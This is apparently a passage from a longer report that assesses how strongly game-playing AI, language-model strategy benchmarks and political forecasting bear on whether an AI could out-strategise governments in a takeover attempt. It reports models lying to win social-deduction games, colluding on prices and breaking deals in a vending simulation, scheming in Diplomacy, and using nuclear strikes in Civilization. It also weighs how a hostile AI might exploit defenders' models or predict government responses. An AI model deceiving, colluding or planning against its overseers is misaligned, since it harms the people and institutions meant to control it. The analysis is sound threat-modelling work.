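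An equilibrium strategy can be safe without winning. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while a player who notices the habit wins every round with paper. Equilibrium play still wins in larger games because people make mistakes that lose points against it. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three. An opponent who chose it 10 per cent of the time would lose an average of 0.1 points a round to a player who kept randomising among the original three.

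A program can find such a strategy by tracking its regrets. If it plays rock and loses to paper, it would have scored 1 point more with paper and 2 more with scissors. It adds these regrets to a running total for each move, then chooses each move with probability proportional to its total. If both sides learn this way over many rounds, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, used a version of this method to work out a rough strategy for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It refined the strategy during each hand, and overnight it filled in gaps that its opponents' bets had exposed. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

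Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker. In 2019 it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. The equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover six-player games, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength came from its results rather than from theory. Pluribus also benefited from poker's ban on deals between players, which left the professionals little opportunity to work together against it.

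### StarCraft and the value of human examples

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and an army in real time and see only what their own units can see. A game takes thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to imitate recordings of human games. Imitation alone put it above 84 per cent of ranked players.

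The human examples mattered a great deal. In a simplified test, a version that learned without them earned a rating of 149, compared with 418 for the game's own "very easy" computer opponent and 1,540 for the version that made full use of human data. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a beginner who builds aircraft will use them badly and lose, so trial and error teaches it to stop building them long before it could learn to fly them well.

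Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies, as when a player switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league. Its main agents learned to beat a wide range of opponents, while "exploiter" agents searched for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The league produced almost 900 different players over 44 days.

DeepMind also limited how quickly AlphaStar could act, so it could not win just by clicking faster than a person. Its peak rate was well below that of human players. In the simplified test, raising the limit made it weaker, possibly because it spent its training on fine control of individual units and learned fewer strategies.

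The final version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of players on the official online ladder, which is an elite level but not the same as beating the world champion. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure whether people could learn to exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

Later work shows that an agent can learn to beat top players at a real-time game with hidden information without human examples. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by self-play, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft, and the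 team's simulator could run more than 40 million frames a second on a single processor. The large amount of practice this allowed may have partly made up for the lack of human game recordings, which AlphaStar learned from.

### Stratego and hidden information on a huge scale

In the board game Stratego, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, and players learn what an enemy piece is when it fights one of theirs. An opponent in Texas hold'em can have 1,326 possible hands, compared with more than 10³³ possible arrangements of an opponent's pieces in Stratego. The most successful poker methods need more computation as hidden information grows, so they were no use for Stratego. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, fell short of the best humans.

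*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in autumn 2026) introduced Ataraxos, a program that closed the gap. It learned from 163 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 45,000 years. Hidden information tends to make such training unstable. If one side bluffs more, the other learns to call its bluffs, so the first side bluffs less, and both may keep adjusting without improving. To avoid this, Ataraxos changed its strategy in large steps early in training, while a strong penalty kept its play varied, then reduced both the steps and the penalty as it improved.

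When choosing a move, Ataraxos uses a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It samples many possible arrangements, plays out each candidate move against them, and shifts its choice towards the moves that turn out well. This takes just over a second on average. The second network learned from Ataraxos's own games, so it guesses as if the opponent plays like Ataraxos, and the program doesn't model the habits of the particular opponent it is facing.

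Ataraxos nevertheless beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 games to 1 with 4 draws. The match lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could spend each game looking for weaknesses to exploit in the next. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the computing power for its main stage cost roughly one five-hundredth as much as DeepNash's.

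MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI* reports the suggestion that Ataraxos could one day help people make real decisions when some facts are hidden. Sokota and colleagues say this would require a fast, accurate simulator of the problem. Their own simulator handled millions of Stratego positions a second, and nobody has anything similar for a cabinet meeting.

### Diplomacy and the loss of the guarantee

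In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. An attack usually needs support from other units, which may belong to another player. Players negotiate in private before each turn and then reveal their orders at the same time, and they are free to break their promises.

A simple game shows why equilibrium play no longer protects anyone. Three players, A, B and C, each write down the name of one of the others. If two players name each other, each takes 1 point from the third. Otherwise nothing happens. If everybody chooses at random, all three average zero and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if B and C agree always to name each other, A loses 2 points every round whatever A writes, even though the game is still zero-sum. A's only hope is to predict what the others will do or persuade one of them to switch sides.

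Equilibria also stop being interchangeable. Everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who brings one country's habit to the other will crash. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) found the same problem in Diplomacy played without messages. Its agent, DORA, learned entirely by self-play and became superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, DORA became good at a way of playing that people don't use, so a single DORA among agents trained on human play did no better than average, while a single human-like agent among DORAs lost badly.

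Researchers got better results by starting from human play. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes an agent that learned to imitate people and then improved each move with the regret method from poker. The method's guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games and some special cases, but the agent ranked in the top 2 per cent of players on a popular Diplomacy website.

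*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) develops the idea further by penalising an agent for straying from human habits. In the basic form of this approach, the probability of a move is proportional to

(probability that a human would choose it) × exp(value of the move / λ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose one move 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the second is worth 1 point more. With λ at 10, the agent chooses the better move 22 per cent of the time, much as people do. With λ at 1 it does so 40 per cent of the time, and with λ at 0.2, 97 per cent. The same formula can predict what other players will do, on the assumption that they play like humans but avoid the worst mistakes. In a tournament with 62 people, two agents built this way had higher average scores than everyone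 who played more than two games.

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, also exchanged messages with other players. Meta trained a language model on messages from about 40,000 online games and joined it to a planning system of the kind just described. The planner predicted each player's moves, partly from their messages, and chose moves for Cicero and its intended partners. The language model then wrote messages to fit that plan. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and placed in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game.

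Cicero is the closest of these systems to a political strategist, but it was a strong player, not clearly a superhuman one. It planned its conversations only for the current turn and did not consider how a promise might affect an ally's trust several turns later. Such planning is much of what a long campaign against governments would involve.

### Gaps in a superhuman Go program

An exact equilibrium strategy in Go would be impossible to exploit, but self-play finds only an approximation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed how bad the approximation can be in some positions. They trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could query the copy for its response to any position but had no access to its internal settings.

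Researchers trained two programs to attack the Go program KataGo. The first tricked a version of KataGo that used no search into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked this trick, the second learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then captured. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a setting far above human strength, and its training used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only a move before it lost the ring.

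The attacker beat KataGo but lost to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. One of Wang's colleagues, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won almost no games against the repaired program, but after more training it won 47 per cent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a longer version of this repair and two other defences. The figures in the table depend on how many positions KataGo searched before each move.

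| Defence | Results of newly trained attackers |
|---|---|
| More training on hand-written ring positions | A new trick won 91% of games at 512 positions; a ring attack won 56% against a later version at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and the defender | One attacker won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096; another won 42% at 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | A ring attack won 78% at 65,536 positions |

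Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already met. *ResTNet* (2024) likewise reports that a mixed type of network greatly reduced the ring attacker's success rate, which had averaged about 70 per cent. But that test used an existing attacker, and the results of Tseng and colleagues suggest that a retrained one might do better. Still, over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, so with enough training, a Go program might eventually require too much computing power to exploit.

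These experiments show that a program can be superhuman on average and still have an unnoticed tendency to make a mistake that a novice would avoid. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many professionals had studied with it, before anyone reported this mistake. Niemeijer's failure to find a weakness in Ataraxos over 20 games is therefore only modest evidence that Ataraxos has none.

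In a takeover attempt, such gaps might help either side. An AI's developers could train attackers against copies of it, while the AI would have no copy of a government to practise on. But if defenders relied on an AI model whose weights anyone could download, a hostile AI could search that model for gaps in the same way.

A top human player can also beat KataGo without a trick if he starts far enough ahead. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he had a two-stone head start and much more thinking time. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), puts the head start at about 17 points. In the second game, Shin settled a large part of the board in the opening, which left KataGo less room to catch up, then mostly protected his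 lead. Governments would begin a conflict with a much larger lead in resources, and they too might do better by limiting what an AI can affect than by trying to out-think it.

### How far the games resemble politics

The table compares the games with the five demands that an open-ended struggle places on a strategist.

| Game | No fixed rules | Many actors with changing aims | Unclear scoring | Slow feedback | No chance to restart |
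|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | No | No | No | No | No |
| Two-player poker | No | No | No | No, though luck obscures each result | No |
| Six-player poker | No | Partly: five opponents, but no deals | No | No, though luck obscures each result | No |
| StarCraft II | No | No | No | No | No |
| Stratego | No | No | No | No | No |
| Diplomacy | No | Mostly: alliances shift, but everyone always wants territory | No | Partly: games against people are slow | Partly: a betrayal lasts for the rest of the game |

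The answer in almost every cell is no. The games differ greatly in how much information they hide and how many choices they offer, and machines have coped with hidden information and with large numbers of choices. But only Diplomacy comes close to fully making even one of the five demands, and DORA, which was trained through self-play, did no better than average in the seven-player game against human-like agents.

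### What the victories are evidence of

These games have shown that machines can bluff, be patient and exercise judgement under uncertainty, which sceptics could once argue only people could do. Libratus bluffed professionals, Ataraxos hid its intentions from the best Stratego player in history, and AlphaStar learned to make investments whose benefits came thousands of steps later. Chess programs routinely give up material for an advantage that a human opponent can't yet see. Nobody programmed these tactics into AlphaZero or Ataraxos, which discovered them because they helped to win. An AI that learned to deceive or to wait in a political struggle would be using the kinds of abilities that machines have already acquired.

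The argument against generalizing from these games is that their structure made the learning possible. A simulator supplied millions of complete contests, each with an undisputed winner, and a program that lost could start again at once. Self-play also solved the problem that Barak and Edelman raised about rewards that come only after many steps. A beginner playing a copy of itself wins about half the time, so it always has successes to learn from. If it were trying to outwit a finance ministry instead, it would fail nearly every time and learn little from each failure.

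Both arguments are sound, but they answer different questions. The victories are strong evidence that superhuman strategy is possible where a system can easily practise against realistic opponents, but weak evidence about other contests, because none of these systems had to succeed at a game it had never practised. Even measuring their skill took repeated play, with 20 games for Ataraxos and 120,000 hands for Libratus. Takeover would be a contest without easy practice, unless somebody found a substitute such as the broad knowledge that language models learn from text.

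A long series of negotiation games could change this verdict. Each game would have different rules, and players would have private goals that shifted partway through. The AI would play each game only once, with no simulator to practise on, against experienced teams who could study records of its earlier games. If it kept beating the best teams across dozens of these games, the lack of a simulator would no longer be a good reason to doubt that machines could be superhuman strategists in politics. If its lead disappeared once the teams had studied its play, the weakness found in KataGo would look like a general problem. If it won with a simulator and lost without one, that would support the sceptics' account of why machines win at games.

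## How general-purpose models perform in unfamiliar strategic contests

General-purpose models, meaning large language models and agents built on them, are partly prepared for a new contest because they have learned from a huge amount of human writing. The same model can attempt a card game, a StarCraft battle and a vending business, while AlphaStar could play only StarCraft. Nobody can play a million practice rounds against a government, so these models' results are more direct evidence about strategy outside games than the results of systems that rely on such practice, even when the general-purpose models score much lower.

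Slay the Spire is a single-player card game in which the player climbs a tower, fights monsters and picks up new cards, and one death ends the run. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous programmer 8e9f, describes an engine that learned the game almost from nothing by playing it about 13.8 million times on a desktop computer. The engine then won 90 of 100 runs with one character at a very high difficulty, but this is evidence of little beyond its skill at Slay the Spire. The best general-purpose model wins about 20 per cent of runs at the hardest setting, and it can also write software or negotiate with a supplier.

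Models have been trained on plenty of advice about popular games, so these contests are only partly unfamiliar to them. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny 2026) reports what is apparently the first win by a language model in NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was even allowed to consult the game's source code, but it still had to survive 37,140 turns. Kenny notes that models often explain a danger in NetHack correctly and then fail to act on that explanation.

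### Tactical play

The research group Epoch AI measures tactical skill with SpireClimb, a benchmark in which models play Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen for long stretches without help. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that the best models could barely beat the game a few months earlier but now win over 90 per cent of runs at the easiest setting. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of runs at the easiest setting and 17 per cent at the hardest. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much cheaper OpenAI model, won 20 per cent at the hardest setting, and the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85 per cent at that setting.

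Small risks compound over a long run, as they did over the airline's ten-step plan, so a player can survive nearly every stage and still lose most runs. If a run had 50 equally dangerous stages, a player who wins 85 per cent of runs would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of dying at each stage. For a player who wins 20 per cent, the chance would be about 3.2 per cent, roughly ten times as high.

Fujiwara (2026) describes a study in which recent AI models struggled in the second half of *Slay the Spire* runs at the highest difficulty because they played too safely (*『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*). A player who avoids hard fights early misses the rewards that make later fights winnable. An agent that avoided every risk to try to keep its options open could lose for the same reason.

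Because Slay the Spire came out nearly a decade ago, Epoch AI also tested models on the 2026 sequel, which they know less about. GPT-6 Astra won 35 per cent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95 per cent for top human players. That setting is easier than the original's hardest setting, but the score suggests that the models are not just repeating old advice. Specialised training still helps a great deal. AlphaDefect, a system built for the sequel, wins about 80 per cent of runs at a very hard setting after making 14.2 billion decisions, according to Kaneko (2026), *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生。142億回の決断と“先読み”で、猛者の領域に*.

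GPT-6 Astra does better in small environments whose rules it has to discover. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places an agent in abstract, turn-based environments where it must explore and work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The model wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. An AI dealing with an unfamiliar institution would need to learn in a similar way, but an institution can change its rules once somebody has worked them out.

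### Writing StarCraft programs in an hour

StarSkirmish tests both programming and adaptation. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave nine models an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, an older game than the one AlphaStar learned. Each model started with a skeleton program that could only gather resources. The model could run practice games, read the logs and revise its program until time ran out. McPheeters repeated this five times per model, then had every finished program play 18 games against each of 13 opponents.

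GPT-6 Astra had the highest score overall, but its programs won only 7 per cent of games (roughly 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written programs.

The best predictor of a model's score was how much it practised against strong opponents. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon started doing this early in the hour, while their programs were still losing, and some of the weaker models rarely or never did. Practice may not explain the whole difference, because better models may also choose their practice better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 practised almost entirely against weaker programs but scored 37 out of 100, about the same as Gemini. Looking for opponents who expose one's mistakes is still a useful strategic habit, but it is much less risky in StarCraft than in politics, where a practice match against the real opponent would reveal the plan.

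### Deception and reading others

In the party game Blood on the Clocktower, an evil team led by a Demon kills players at night, while the good players try to work out who the Demon is and vote to execute it by day. Only the evil players know who is on which side. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games in which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. GPT-6 Astra came first, 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should win this share of games:

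1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a gap of 430 points, that is about 92 per cent.

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the Demon and pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who learns which players might be evil. An evil teammate whose power worked even after death suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them then used a power to confirm that the executed player had been evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

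Claude Opus 5.5 set a more elaborate trap for Opus 4.6. The good players had identified the Demon, but one of the Demon's teammates realised that she would secretly become the new Demon if he died. She joined the call to execute him and proposed executing the player who claimed to be the Saint if the game continued. Executing the real Saint gives the evil team an immediate win. The Saint accepted the deal because he expected the Demon's death to end the game.

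These plays required the models to keep track of what each player knew and coordinate a lie that could survive questioning. That is closer to political intrigue than bluffing in poker is. But the players being fooled were also AI models, and an Elo rating only compares the players who took part. If every model were a poor liar and an even worse judge of lies, the best one could still win 92 per cent of its games.

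Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, adds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lie almost equally well. Blanco attributes OpenAI's advantage to playing the good side, where its models are more sceptical of isolated evidence. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, who could choose the model that is hardest to fool.

Simulated businesses test whether models keep their promises. In Vending-Bench, created by the testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-business version, which averages each model's results over five runs and includes suppliers who work against the agent. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, models run rival machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an August round in which Claude Opus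 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. They started coordinating prices after learning they would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

GPT-5.6 Sol broke the deal but did not finish first. We can't tell whether breaking it helped or hurt, because the models may also have differed in how well they managed their stock. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, models in the competitive version knew they were in a simulation. They might behave differently if they thought the money was real.

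A model's willingness to deceive can also affect its score. When the media company Every had earlier models play Diplomacy, the game that Meta built Cicero for, OpenAI's o3 schemed against its rivals, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. A model that loses this way may be able to betray an ally but unwilling to do it.

### Noticing that a long plan has stopped working

*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the Tony Blair Institute, describes the clearest failure of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored over 99 per cent on the researcher's earlier quiz about British law and government. That quiz tested only knowledge, while the game Civilization VI tests whether an agent can use what it knows. Players build up countries over hundreds of turns and can win in six ways, including science, culture, religion and diplomacy.

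The agent had 76 software tools for examining the game and acting in it. By the middle of one game, it had the dominant trade network, allies on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for about 100 turns, and by the time the agent noticed, it had no peaceful way to stop France. Every countermeasure it tried failed. It destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear devices, but France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

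The essay attributes such failures to a "sensorium effect". A human player sees the map, the moving armies and the warning banners all at once, but the agent learned only what it asked about. Its main status report listed its money, research and cities in four lines of text, with no map. Better tools would probably help but might not be enough. In another game, the agent played as India and built a powerful scientific economy while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns. The agent missed the threat even though it had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

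Deciding what to check is part of strategy. Human leaders can't watch everything either, so they depend on officials who bring them bad news without being asked. An AI might assign some of its copies to do this, but it would first have to recognise that it needed to.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness to test whether models can learn from failed plans. Epoch AI looks for games that models are initially bad at but could plausibly learn. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times and can reach up to 21 objectives each time. Only the better of its last two attempts counts, so it can use the first eight to experiment. It has to keep notes because it cannot hold every detail of so many games in its working memory.

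Early models hardly improved with practice. They repeated the same strategies, and outside auditors found uncorrected contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes. By October 2026, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have on average outscored the median human participant and occasionally matched the top one.

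GPT-6 Astra's first results were higher still, because it found a way to use one card to avoid much of the game's difficulty. Epoch AI then banned the card so that the benchmark would measure broader skills. The ban was reasonable, but finding the trick was itself good strategy. The best human player had used the trick too, while earlier models had played the card without discovering it.

The improvement in Earthborne Rangers depends on eight practice runs. The Civilization agent had to notice its mistake during the game that counted, and an AI attempting a takeover would likewise have to notice its mistakes during the actual attempt.

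### Which ability improved fastest

| Ability | Change during 2026 | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical play | From barely beating Slay the Spire to winning 98% at the easiest setting in about six months | Far behind top players at the hardest setting |
| Deception and reading others | A gain of 430 Elo points in seven months | Not known, since only models played |
| Noticing that a plan has failed | From almost no learning in Earthborne Rangers to a gain of two to five objectives | Above the median participant after rehearsal |

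Tactical play has probably improved fastest. The difficulty of Slay the Spire is fixed, so rising scores directly indicate progress. The Clocktower ratings also show rapid progress, but they don't measure how large that progress would look to a skilled human player.

Models seem worse at noticing a failing plan than at the other two abilities. This judgement is less certain because the Civilization essay appeared in June, before GPT-6 Astra, and a newer model might have spotted the French threat sooner. But Patel tested that model and its rivals in the autumn and still saw limits in their long-term strategy.

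This uneven progress matters for takeover because an AI with good tactics and a talent for deception could do well in the first weeks of a campaign, then keep following a plan its opponents had already defeated. Slow, indirect measures, such as quietly reducing what it can access, might work better for governments than an open confrontation that it would recognise at once.

### How test conditions affect the scores

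Tools can affect a result more than a new model does. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard interface and 99.9 per cent with another, which ARC Prize says preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A low score may therefore be due to the interface rather than the model. Capable agents can fix this problem themselves. Kenny had expected a model to need a carefully handmade interface to win NetHack, but GPT-6 Astra wrote its own and won on its third attempt.

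StarSkirmish gave the models one hour, much less than people usually spend on a competitive StarCraft program, so the 7 per cent does not fairly compare human and machine ability. On the other hand, the games used only three small maps, and McPheeters says that real tournaments are considerably harder. Luck also affects the scores. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst programs were 18 points apart, while its average was within two points of the averages for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, so another five runs could easily put those three in a different order.

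The same memory setting can help one model and harm another. During a long task, the software around a model periodically summarizes the conversation. In Earthborne Rangers, summarizing at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Someone who tested both models at only one setting could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which learned better.

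The choice of opponents is the most serious limitation. Slay the Spire and NetHack have no opponent who studies the player, and the StarCraft programs do not rewrite themselves between games. The Clocktower and vending opponents do respond, but they are also models and may share weaknesses that an experienced negotiator would not have. Copies of one model on the same team might also find it unusually easy to guess each other's intentions, which would make the Clocktower results less relevant to cooperation between different AIs but more relevant to a plot among copies.

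General benchmarks cannot fill these gaps. StarSkirmish scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with a widely used index of overall AI ability, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They correlated more strongly with results in olympiad programming and unusual machine-learning tasks. Nine models are too few to prove much, but the weak correlation is another reason to test strategy separately.

### What a convincing test would contain

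A better test would use a strategy game that lasts several hundred turns and is new, so neither models nor people could have read about it. Partway through, the testers would secretly change something so that the leading side's plan slowly failed. They would then count how many turns that side took to change course.

In half the games, a neutral assistant would announce the change. If the models responded as well as people did with the announcement but much later than people without it, their weakness would be in deciding what to look at, which better tools might fix. If they kept to the old plan even after the announcement, their weakness would be in judgement.

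The opponents should be teams of experienced people with AI tools, since a government would have them too. People should also play one another under the same conditions. Human players also overlook slow threats, so without that comparison it is hard to know how badly the Civilization agent did.

The main obstacle to testing models against people is cost. Testers would need about 200 games to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 60 per cent from one of 50 per cent. If each game took six people ten hours, at the $30 an hour that Epoch AI paid its participants, the total would be $360,000, and experts would charge more. Patel spent about $20,000 on his whole project, which helps explain why models usually play each other. But even a few million dollars would be a small expense for a leading AI company.

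Testers should run the model with several memory settings and let it build its own tools, so that a bad interface doesn't hide its ability. They should also tell it explicitly that both it and the human players are allowed to lie. Otherwise they could mistake a model that refuses to deceive people for one that doesn't know how.

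## How predictable governments and institutions are in unprecedented crises

An AI that quickly noticed when a plan was failing would still have to predict how governments would respond to a replacement. Its chances of success depend partly on how predictable officials are, and games can't show that. Political forecasting gives better evidence, because researchers have been recording people's predictions and checking them since the 1980s.

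### Political forecasts and how they decay

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from people who studied politics and economics for a living. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that they rated the likelihood of three outcomes for each event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts beat undergraduates but did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. They were no more accurate in their own specialities than outside them. The better forecasters drew on many ideas and, when events surprised them, revised their estimates about 59 per cent as far as probability theory required, compared with 19 per cent for experts who applied one big idea to everything.

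*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) says the project never showed experts to be as bad as dart-throwing chimps, though people often sum up these results with that comparison. It does say that experts had trouble beating a simple extrapolation from past frequencies when predicting changes of leader or policy. A plan against a government would depend on predicting such changes.

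In the same paper, Tetlock and his colleagues measure how much less accurate forecasts become over longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also predicted changes to national borders. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

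Forecast errors grew by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year for borders, which adds up to 0.05 and 0.125 over 25 years. Nuclear specialists did better than other forecasters, with an average error of 0.034 against 0.057, while border specialists had no advantage. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Crises also move faster than the subjects in the study, which the researchers chose for their slow pace to give forecasters a fair chance.

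Later tournaments showed that some people are reliably good at shorter-term forecasts. From 2011, a US intelligence research agency had teams compete to predict world events, mostly less than a year ahead. Tetlock's team won, partly by picking out its most accurate volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, and having them work together.

### AI forecasters draw level

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to humans and machines. A year earlier, De Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

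*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, which is a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The tie doesn't prove that the teams were equally good, and four of the professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten.

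ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, gives a better idea of how much even the best forecasters miss. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for ordinary people, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. A forecaster could get 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to everything that happened and a 31.1 per cent chance to everything that didn't.

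The comparison between superforecasters and AI systems is less precise than the decimal places in their scores suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences between their questions and the ones AI systems answer now.

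People and AI systems may have such similar scores because most of the remaining error comes from events that nobody could foresee. If so, AI scores should level off soon. If AI systems are instead passing the human level on their way up, as they did in chess, their scores will keep rising. A few more years of results should show which is happening.

### Predicting the reply to one's own hidden move

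Questions in forecasting tournaments are about events that the forecaster doesn't influence. A typical question in Wilson's series is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. But a strategist needs to know how someone will respond to each action the strategist is considering.

Suppose two airlines want to merge. Anyone can estimate whether the regulator will block the merger, because the companies' filings are public and journalists and investors discuss them. It is harder for the airlines to estimate whether giving up certain routes would change the regulator's mind, but they can at least ask their lawyers or sound out the regulator. An AI with a secret plan could do neither openly, and no one would publish estimates of how the government would respond to a move only the AI knew about.

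Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to "what if" questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "what if" questions and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on "what if" questions.

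Even a correct answer to a "what if" question can mislead a planner. Governments may act more forcefully after incidents that companies announce, but companies may announce only the incidents that are too serious to hide. A planner who concluded that secrecy would prevent a forceful response would have mistaken the effect of seriousness for the effect of publicity. The institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

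Tournament organisers also decide which events are worth predicting and list the possible answers. In a real conflict, the planner has to choose the questions, and the response that ruins the plan may come from an agency the planner never thought to ask about.

### Routines, laws and bargaining

Governments are often easier to predict than the people in them. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways, each suggesting a different way to predict what a government will do.

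| Allison's model | What produces a government's decision | What a forecaster needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | One decision-maker choosing the best means to its goals | The government's goals and options |
| Organisational process | Agencies following their standard procedures | Existing routines, plans and equipment |
| Governmental politics | Bargaining among officials with different interests | Who takes part, what they want and how much influence they have |

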